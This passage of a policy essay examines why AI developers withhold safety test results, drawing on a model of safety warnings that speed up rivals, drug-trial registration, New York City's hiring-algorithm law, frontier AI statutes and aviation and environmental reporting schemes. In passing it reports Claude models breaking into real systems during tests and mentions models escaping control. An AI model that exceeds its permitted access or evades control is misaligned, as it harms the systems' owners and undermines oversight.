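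Speed can't explain why some results never appear, but the subject of the test sometimes can. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not for chemical ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A company afraid of looking weak would have had as much reason to avoid the biology tests, so Anthropic probably focused on the risk it thought was greater. Legal risk is a better explanation for the missing child-safety results for image generators, since a tester who gets a model to produce illegal images may be committing a crime.

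Wan and colleagues found that developers commonly report scores without the methods behind them. Trade secrecy would produce this pattern, but a developer that had put little effort into a test of dangerous capabilities would also prefer to keep its methods private.

Weak results are probably not the main reason companies publish so few safety tests, because too many companies publish none for strong or weak models. Fear of looking weak could still explain why a company that normally publishes a test leaves it out for one model, but these counts don't track individual tests closely enough to show how often that happens.

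### How a safety warning can speed up a rival

A developer might also stay silent because its model is too capable. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability in its model, such as the ability to find serious software flaws. Publishing a warning would reduce the risk of an accident by letting defenders patch the software, but could raise it if a rival laboratory concludes that the first has made a breakthrough and hurries to catch up.

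In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories that find such a hazard are advanced, meaning they have reached a milestone that their rival could still match. A warning proves that the hazard exists but doesn't reveal whether the laboratory is advanced. If the rival speeds up, it gains 4 when the laboratory is advanced and loses 6 when it isn't. The rival therefore expects to gain from speeding up only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above 60%.

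Suppose first that every laboratory with a hazard published a warning. The rival would put the chance that the laboratory was advanced at 70% and speed up every time. An advanced laboratory would then lose 3 units, because it has a valuable lead, while any other laboratory would lose only 1. Advanced laboratories would therefore start withholding their warnings. If they withheld too many, most warnings would come from laboratories with no lead, and the rival would stop reacting.

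The two sides settle in between, where the rival speeds up after only some warnings. Let *b* be the benefit that a laboratory gets from reporting, *k* its cost of preparing the report, *x* the chance that the rival speeds up, and *K* the laboratory's loss if it does. The laboratory publishes if

*k* ≤ *b* − *Kx*

When *b* is 4, the rival speeds up after 60.6% of warnings. An advanced laboratory then publishes only if its report costs less than 2.18, while any other laboratory publishes if its report costs up to 3.39. Because report costs are spread evenly between 0 and 12, 18% of advanced laboratories publish, compared with 28% of the others. Exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and keeping to its plan.

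A government might subsidize warnings with money, publicity or legal protection. More laboratories would then publish them, including more advanced ones. But the rival would respond by speeding up more often, which would discourage some advanced laboratories from publishing. In the middle range of subsidies, these effects cancel out, and the share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 60%. A regulator who looked only at the warnings would see more of the same kind and could miss that the race had sped up.

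In the example, each warning cuts the chance of an accident by three percentage points, but a rival that speeds up in response adds four. Warnings therefore reduce accidents only if the rival speeds up after fewer than three-quarters of them.

| Subsidy | Advanced laboratories that report a hazard | Other laboratories that report a hazard | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in the chance of an accident (percentage points) |
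|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel added | 31.3% | 32.6% | 8.3% | −0.159 |

In Ding's model, a small subsidy for warnings helps, but a large one makes accidents more likely than if nobody could issue warnings at all. Without a subsidy, a laboratory publishes a warning only to protect itself from a shared accident, and only if the warning prevents more harm than the race adds. Unpaid warnings therefore always reduce the risk. Ding notes that a laboratory might still publish too few of them, because it ignores the benefit to everyone else. With so little reward, another possible outcome is that nobody warns, because each laboratory expects its rival to take any warning as a sure sign of progress.

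**A confidential channel.** In the last row of the table, laboratories can also report privately to a smaller group of defenders. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use this channel, and the rest report publicly. The rival reacts to only one public warning in twelve. If it reacted more often, all the advanced laboratories would report privately, and public warnings would no longer be worth reacting to. More laboratories report in total, and accidents fall by more than six times as much as they do with the same subsidy but no private channel.

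The size of these effects depends on numbers that Ding chose for illustration. Ding also assumes that a warning is the rival's only clue to a model's strength. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview came with benchmark results, so competitors could judge the model's strength directly. And if a lab's lead were too large to close, a warning might discourage its rival instead.

Evidence that rivals react this way is limited. Ding could not establish that OpenAI changed any release because of the Mythos warning. OpenAI has said it began work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. That shows how fast a laboratory can respond to news of a competitor's progress, but the news wasn't a safety warning.

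If developers hide weakness, the missing results should come from the less capable models, whereas if they fear helping a rival, the results should be missing from the more capable ones. The most prominent warnings of 2026 came from leading developers, which seems to count against Ding's explanation. But leading developers also find more hazards, so they could publish the most warnings and still withhold the largest share of what they find. A company could also have both motives, and might leave out a poor programming score while withholding evidence that its model is alarmingly good at hacking.

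### Data that would separate the motives

Researchers could begin with open-weight models, because anyone can test them. They could choose models whose developer published no result on a certain safety test, run the test themselves, and compare the scores with those of similar models for which the same developer did publish results. Lower scores among the models without published results would support the weak-results explanation. Higher scores would point to concern about revealing hazardous details or fear of rivals. If the scores were about the same, cost, speed or indifference would be a more likely explanation. The comparison would be rough, because the SemiAnalysis count includes only 31 published results. Researchers would also need to elicit every model's capabilities equally thoroughly.

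For closed models, researchers need a record of each test the developer ran, with the date, the score and the reason for publishing or withholding the result. The reporting format that Reuel and colleagues propose covers whether evaluators tested earlier versions without reporting the results, when each audience received the results, and what legal or strategic limits applied to publication. Ding goes further and suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold compulsory, confidential test logs and compare them with the public warnings.

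Outsiders working within a company could check such logs against what employees remember. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes giving independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has to systems, staff and documents. The testing organization METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. If an evaluator found that staff had finished a test, discussed the low score and then removed it from the system card, that would be stronger evidence than any count of missing results.

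Trade secrecy and hazardous detail will be harder to tell apart, since both lead a company to share results privately rather than publicly. Time might help distinguish them, because the commercial value of a testing method should fade once the model is obsolete, while instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous. A company that still withholds its elicitation methods for a harmless programming test three years later would need a different reason. The best evidence that fear of being sued keeps companies from publishing would be if a change in the law protected them from lawsuits and this led them to release results they already held.

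## Rules that make testing and reporting compulsory

The compulsory test logs that Ding suggests would show which results a developer had withheld, but they wouldn't require it to run any tests. Laws about testing can separately require a firm to preregister a test, run it, report the result, or hold evidence for its advertising claims.

| Duty | Can the firm still skip the test? | Can it run a weak version? | Can it withhold the result? |
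|---|---|---|---|
| **Register the test** | Yes | Yes, but the weak design is on record | Yes, but outsiders can see that a result is missing |
| **Run the test** | No | Yes, unless the law specifies the test | Yes |
| **Report the result** | Yes, and it has more reason to | Yes | No, if the regulator can find out who has tested |
| **Prove a marketing claim** | Only if it drops the claim | Only if the evidence still fits the claim | Yes, unless the regulator asks for it |

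None of these duties stops a vendor from banning outside tests in its contracts.

A duty to report can backfire when it is the only duty, as in the worked example where no developer tested. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has all four duties. It must run trials, tell the FDA about them in advance, give the FDA the results and limit its advertising to what the evidence supports.

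The duty to prove a claim already covers AI products, as the DoNotPay case showed. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that a company called Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it was only 53% accurate in a test on general text, little better than guessing. The underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing, so good results on student essays would not have supported a claim about text in general. But a developer can avoid this duty by saying less, for example by advertising its model's coding ability without making any claim about hacking.

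### The 2007 law on drug trials

A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials that opened in 2000. Many companies made little use of it until 2005, when leading medical journals began refusing papers on unregistered trials. Congress made the law stricter in 2007. Sponsors of most drug trials, other than the earliest small safety studies, must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post results within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The FDA can fine a late sponsor up to $10,000 a day, a limit that rises with inflation.

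At first, a company could drop a failed drug without reporting its trials, because the duty to post results did not cover products the FDA had never approved. A rule that took effect in January 2017 extended this duty to later trials of unapproved products.

Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the 4,209 trials that were due, and had done so on time for 41%. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed, to Acceleron Pharma over a trial in kidney cancer. Through 2024 the agency had issued only a few such notices and had not fined anyone.

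Fear of losing business does not explain this record well. Companies had the most to lose from a bad result, yet their odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and similar sponsors. Drug companies employ people to file these reports and want to please their regulator, while a professor whose trial ended two years ago has moved on to another grant. Many of the missing results therefore probably went unreported through neglect, and even a small fine might have led sponsors to report them.

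Registration also helps only if somebody compares the register with the published paper. Goldacre's COMPare project did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. Only nine had reported exactly the outcomes specified in advance. The other papers left out planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosing the change.

### Large heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) contains the most striking figures in favor of registration. Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, each of which cost more than $500,000 a year and was funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. They counted a trial as a success if the treatment significantly improved the primary outcome, the one measure the researchers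 meant to judge it by.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

If registration had made no difference and nothing else had changed, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 times. Kaplan and Irvin favor the explanation that the earlier researchers could measure many things and present whichever came out best. Seven of the 30 early papers did not name a primary outcome, while all the later ones did.

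Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results, those 12 might have been reported as successes. With the two actual successes, which may be among the 12, the total would be 12 to 14 positive trials, or 48% to 56%. The upper figure is almost the same as the rate before 2000.

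This is suggestive, but every early trial was unregistered and every late one was registered, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. Later trials were no more likely to test a treatment against an active drug, since about 60% of the early trials and 64% of the late ones used a placebo. Industry funding was common in the later trials, but it should have pushed them toward more positive results. Journals' preference for positive results can't easily explain the fall either, because researchers published nearly all trials of this size.

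Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, so new treatments had less to add. NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones. The agency may have picked questions whose answers were in doubt.

The measure of success also changed. By a rough count from the published list of trials, 16 of the 30 trials before 2000 used a stand-in such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Stand-ins are easier to improve than survival. A 1995 trial of menopausal hormones counts as a success because the treatment improved cholesterol, but a much larger trial published in 2002 measured heart disease itself and found that a combined hormone treatment caused harm. The change in measures explains only part of the decline, however. Among trials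 that measured deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes, seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards.

Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most of them probably registered while they were already running. Registering partway through a trial still fixes the main measure before publication, but it is weaker protection than registering at the start. NHLBI's own oversight may also explain part of the effect that the paper credits to the register.

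Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot claim that registration caused the drop from 57% to 8%. The 12 trials with a benefit on another measure are better evidence than that drop, because they show directly how often researchers would have had something positive to report if they hadn't had to follow a plan. An AI developer that runs 20 benchmarks has the same opportunity to find a positive result, and none of the AI laws described below requires it to name its main benchmark in advance.

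### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 makes testing compulsory for AI software that scores or ranks people who apply for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the software's results differ by sex and race. The employer must also post the audit on its website and tell applicants about the software. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

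The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by the most successful group's rate. If the software advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.70 complies as long as it publishes it.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents in October and November 2023 as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

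These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and only one of them will have to test it. For example, an employer that considers a software score, an interview and a work sample needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if all three count equally and the score isn't used to overrule the others.

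The researchers wrote to employers to ask about missing documents. Twenty-six replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using the tools the law covers for jobs in New York. Outsiders cannot check the other companies' answers. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for a missing document whose absence may or may not be lawful. The total number of employers covered by the law is also unknown.

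Some employers seem to have had their tools audited and withheld the results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The auditors also thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below 0.80, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. One employer had posted an audit with low ratios in two categories and taken it down before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the software.

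An employer's lawyer could find silence sensible. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and only if someone complains and the city acts. A published ratio of 0.70 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal rule protected employers who published an audit because a city required it. The motive here is fear of a lawsuit, but fear of looking weak would give a firm the same reason to risk a small fine rather than publish a damaging number.

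The city's enforcement did little to change this calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city agency, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements.

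Better inspectors would help, but the law's design also needs to change. The city could require every employer that uses hiring software to file either an audit or a signed statement of why it doesn't need one, and put both in a single public register. Filing neither would then be a violation, and inspectors could check whether the stated reasons were true. Inspectors would still have to find employers that use hiring software but file nothing and claim to have none.

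### Testing duties for the largest AI models

The European Union, California and New York have adopted rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. The European and Californian rules are in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, and that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's SB 53.

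| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Passed, but not yet in force |
| **Who must assess risks** | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk," which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same as California |
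| **Who chooses the tests** | The developer, within standards set by the Act and the code | The developer | The developer |
| **Must it report weak or null results?** | Yes, to the regulator | Yes, in summary | Yes, in summary |
| **Who sees them** | The EU's AI Office, and the public in some cases | The public, but the state alone for risks from internal use | The same as California |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

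The penalties differ greatly in size. A 3% fine would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A $1 million state fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the state laws fully cover, and a much smaller share for a large one. A developer that would lose one big customer over a poor score might prefer to pay the state fine.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test those models with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. Developers must document the results for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission can also test a model itself if the documents leave it with doubts. In November 2025 it proposed changes to the Act that would delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but keep these testing and documentation duties.

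A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but must still obey the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model before they release it in Europe. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

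The code also addresses weak elicitation, which the American laws do not. Signatories must make a serious effort to bring out a model's abilities, and must give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model did in each relevant test. An official reading those examples could notice if a tester gave up early or the model lacked basic tools. Buyers can't make the same check, because the full reports are confidential and signatories must publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce a risk.

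The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments that its framework calls for, along with their results. California's law is similar in structure. Under both laws, a developer that promises a test in its framework and then skips it breaks the law.

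Either law would have changed some past behavior. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 a month after releasing the model, while both laws require a large developer to publish by launch day. But Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 puts into law what the major companies already say they do, so it should affect the less careful companies most.

Developers keep a lot of discretion. They don't have to run tests that were never in their framework, and they can delete a test from it if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This at least leaves a public record, unlike when a company quietly drops a study, and an outsider could ask whether the deletion followed a poor result.

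Like New York City's employers, the developer helps decide when the duty applies. A new report is due for a "substantially modified" version of a model, and the developer must explain in its framework how it judges whether a change is substantial. This wording allows claims like Google's that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro also covered an updated Deep Think. A state lawyer could challenge such a claim, but would first need to know what had changed inside the model.

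A summary can also hide a weak result. If a developer's danger threshold is 50% on a hacking test, it can truthfully report that its model stayed below the threshold whether the model scored 12% or 49%. The state learns what it mainly wants to know, but customers can't tell a weak model from a strong one, so these laws will rarely expose an overrated product. The vagueness does have an advantage for regulators worried about catastrophe, because a developer that can leave an embarrassing score out of its summary has less reason to avoid the test.

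The laws would do little about the ordinary quality of AI models. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a weapon, an autonomous attack or crime, or a model that escapes control. An AI lawyer that invents cases doesn't meet this definition. Developers with less revenue need to publish only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, so a struggling company with a mediocre model may not have to report any results.

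Developers may black out trade secrets and information that would endanger security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Reporting the lowest of 27 hacking scores as if it were the only one would probably violate that rule, though the law does not require developers to list their test runs.

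New York requires large developers to register themselves and their owners by January 1, but the registration does not cover their tests. The state is still building its capacity to check on developers. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the new office had hired its first full-time employee. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Local Law 144 shows the risk when such an office lacks the skill or staff to judge whether an excuse is valid.

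A law signed on July 6 makes Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Illinois auditors will check whether a developer followed its own framework. That should catch a promised test that was never run, but a developer that promised only easy tests can still pass.

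Tests written into a statute can quickly go out of date, which is a good argument for letting developers choose them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Doctors have measured heart attacks for decades, but leading models went from never beating The Last Ones to beating it routinely within a few months, so a statute that named that test would already be out of date. The legislature could instead let an expert body set the tests and replace them as models improve, which would solve the problem of speed without leaving the choice to the company being tested.

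### Could federal law override the states?

The state duties may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law without one.

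The pressure may still have influenced Colorado, which rewrote its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft of the FRONTIER Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

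In November Trahan called for the bill to set a floor instead, so that stricter state laws would survive and federal law would override weaker ones. States could then close gaps in their own acts, for example by requiring developers to register tests in advance, which a federal ceiling would prevent. But someone would have to decide whether a law that requires more tests and less publicity is stricter than one that requires fewer tests and more publicity. The House is more likely to start from a floor once Democrats take control in January. At the end of November 2026, no federal statute had displaced the state laws.

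### What happened when a regulator released hidden reports

Disclosure can also change what other firms build. Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA when a device may have injured someone, and the FDA normally posts these reports in a public database. For about 20 years, it let the makers of certain devices file summaries that the public could not see. In 2019, after journalists reported on the practice, the FDA ended the exemption and released about 6 million reports at once.

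Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, studied the markets for those devices and found that the rate of innovation fell by 17%. It fell mainly because of what firms learned about their competitors' products, and less because they lost their own secrecy. The decline was smaller in markets where products had no close substitutes. Firms introduced fewer novel devices, but the new ones were safer and of higher quality.

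An opponent of compulsory disclosure could argue that the 17% drop in new devices harms patients. If a market that produced 100 new devices a year now produces 83, some patients may be waiting for a treatment that would have helped them. The move toward smaller improvements adds to this worry, because a cautious company may give up on the rare device that changes how doctors treat a disease.

But the earlier rate was not a neutral baseline, because before 2019 companies were deciding what to build without knowing how often similar devices had failed. Some presumably copied designs that looked safe only because the failures were hidden. If a company abandons such a project after reading its competitor's injury reports, patients lose nothing and the company saves money. The rise in safety and quality suggests that patients could do without at least some of the devices that were never developed.

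Competition is another possible explanation. A company that learns its rival's product is worse than everyone thought may conclude that it doesn't need to improve its own by much. The reduced innovation would then be a real loss, even though the information was true. This effect should be strongest where products are close substitutes, which is where the decline was larger. But companies also learn most about their own designs from very similar products, so that pattern fits both explanations.

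On balance, the study looks more like evidence of a correction, though one with a downside that nobody has measured. A count of new devices is not enough to confirm this, because researchers would need to know how patients fared afterwards and whether the devices that companies dropped resembled the ones with bad records.

The result is almost the reverse of Ding's model, where a warning suggests that a competitor is strong and makes its rival hurry. The device reports revealed that competitors were weaker than they seemed. If AI developers had to publish the poor scores they now keep private, some of their rivals might feel less pressure to rush. But customers would also find it easier to leave for a better product, which would increase the pressure. The comparison is limited because injury reports reach a manufacturer even if it doesn't look for them, while test scores exist only if someone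 runs the tests.

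## Protections that make a bad result safe to report

A developer that expects a bad result to ruin it will look for exemptions from a testing law or run the weakest test the law allows. Protections can make a bad result less damaging, but each covers only some of what a firm might lose.

| What a firm may lose by reporting a shortfall | Protection that could reduce the loss | What remains exposed |
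|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Time to fix the product before publication, or publication without names | Customers may notice the problem themselves |
| **Share price** | The same delay | A listed company may have to tell investors about a serious problem anyway |
| **Lawsuits** | A law that keeps the report out of court | Plaintiffs can use other evidence of the fault |
| **Fines and other regulatory action** | Lower penalties for firms that report their own violations | Serious harm and deliberate violations |
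| **Advantage to rivals** | Removal of trade secrets, and limits on testers who move to a competitor | The score itself |

Sales and share price are the hardest to protect, because customers and investors need the information most. Most existing schemes protect against penalties instead, and the best known comes from aviation.

### How pilots report their mistakes

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the accident led to the US Aviation Safety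 Reporting System (ASRS).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, so pilots may hesitate to report their own mistakes to it. The FAA started a reporting program in 1975 but soon asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has received them since April 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file reports. The ID strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and group reports about the same event. If a report describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart, the analysts can send an alert without names to an organization that could fix it. They may also phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the ID strip as proof of filing, deletes its record of the name and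 destroys the original report. The most useful reports go into a public database, with company names also removed (NASA, 2021).

The immunity is narrower than the confidentiality. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to use the reports for enforcement, but the agency can still learn of a violation from someone else. It may then record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

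- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. Gilbert (2007) points out in *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* that each report protects only the person named on its ID strip, so two pilots in the same cockpit have to file separately.

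NASA's reporting program received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. By its fiftieth anniversary, the program had collected over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

### Did the reports make flying safer?

Some small improvements are easy to trace. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that could be hard to see in bad weather. NASA also credits the system with contributing to larger changes, including collision-avoidance equipment, but says the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable." Flying has become safer since 1976 for many other reasons, such as better aircraft and training.

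The number of reports doesn't resolve the question either. A New York Times analysis, quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog, found that near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade. This could mean that flying had become more dangerous or that people were reporting more. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

There is better evidence that people report more when they feel protected. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, describes how US air traffic controllers filed far more reports once they had their own voluntary program. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* surveyed 539 pilots based in Europe about "just culture," a policy of not punishing honest mistakes. Of these pilots, 84% trusted their airline's just culture, and 33% admitted failing to report something or leaving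 part of it out. In an earlier survey of Australian pilots, 57% trusted their airline and 53% admitted the same. The two groups may differ in other ways, so trust may not explain the whole gap.

Someone also has to act on the reports. Connell writes in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS does not monitor or demand corrective action, because taking sides could make people less willing to report. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* reports more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial airplanes there from October 2021 to December 2024. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyze the data well enough or act in time, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures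 Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). An AI regulator could fail in the same way if it collected confidential test results but had no duty to respond to them.

### Why a company's report on its own product is different

Pilots can learn from an anonymous report about a confusing chart because they share the problem. But when a developer reports that its model is worse at programming than its advertisements claim, customers need to know which model it is. Leaving out the name would protect the developer but withhold the information customers need.

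Anonymity is also harder in AI than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might have flown a given route. Only a handful of companies make leading models, so a few details about a model's size or release date could identify it.

Pilots often have a reason to report an event quickly, since a controller or the other pilot may report it too. A developer may be the only one that knows about a poor test result, so it may have less reason to come forward. A pilot also mainly needs protection from the FAA, while a developer could lose customers, and no regulator can promise that they will stay.

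The closest AI equivalent to aviation's incident reporting would be a scheme that protects individual employees. An engineer who misconfigured a test could report the mistake without fear of being fired, and other companies could check for the same error. This would suit incidents like the ones in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, but it wouldn't help customers compare products.

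### Reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties to companies that find, report and correct their own violations of environmental law. A civil penalty usually has two parts, one based on the seriousness of the violation and one that takes back the money the company saved by breaking the law. If the company meets nine conditions, the EPA waives all of the first part but can still collect the second.

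The firm must find the violation through an audit or a similar system, report it within 21 days, correct it, and take steps to prevent another. Violations that caused serious harm don't qualify, and neither do those found through monitoring that the law already required. A firm that meets every condition except systematic discovery can get a 75% reduction instead. EPA says it will not routinely ask for audit reports or recommend criminal prosecution of firms that qualify.

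Confessing saves a firm money only if its chance of being caught is high enough. Suppose a factory saved $400,000 by not installing a filter, and the full penalty would be $1 million. If it confesses, it pays $400,000. If it says nothing, it expects to pay $300,000 at a 30% chance of being caught and $500,000 at a 50% chance, so confessing is cheaper only in the second case. Without the policy, it would pay the full $1 million whether it confessed or was caught, so confessing would never save it money.

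Nearly 28,000 facilities used the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to an EPA figure quoted in EHS Daily Advisor, which also says the agency refused relief because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) reports 538 disclosures or agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities. The agency concluded 2,127 civil cases that year.

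These counts don't show whether the policy increased auditing. Some firms would have done the same audits anyway, and firms don't have to tell EPA about an audit that found nothing wrong. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, found that the typical disclosed violation was minor compared with those EPA found itself. Many disclosures concerned missing paperwork rather than pollution. Firms may have used the policy mostly for problems that would do them little harm to admit.

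Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they had legal immunity for violations they reported. States differ in how much protection they add. According to Butler Snow's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities*, Mississippi and Colorado reduce penalties by law and limit the use of audits as evidence, while Alabama and Louisiana offer no protection for voluntary disclosure.

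An AI developer has less to gain from such a policy. A weak model is usually legal, so there is no fine to reduce. The policy would help more if the shortfall broke a law, for example because the developer had advertised an accuracy it could not support.

### Safe harbors for AI testing

A *safe harbor* is a rule that protects people or firms from specified penalties if they test or report in a prescribed way. In AI, outside researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued, and developers risk penalties for what they discover about their own products.

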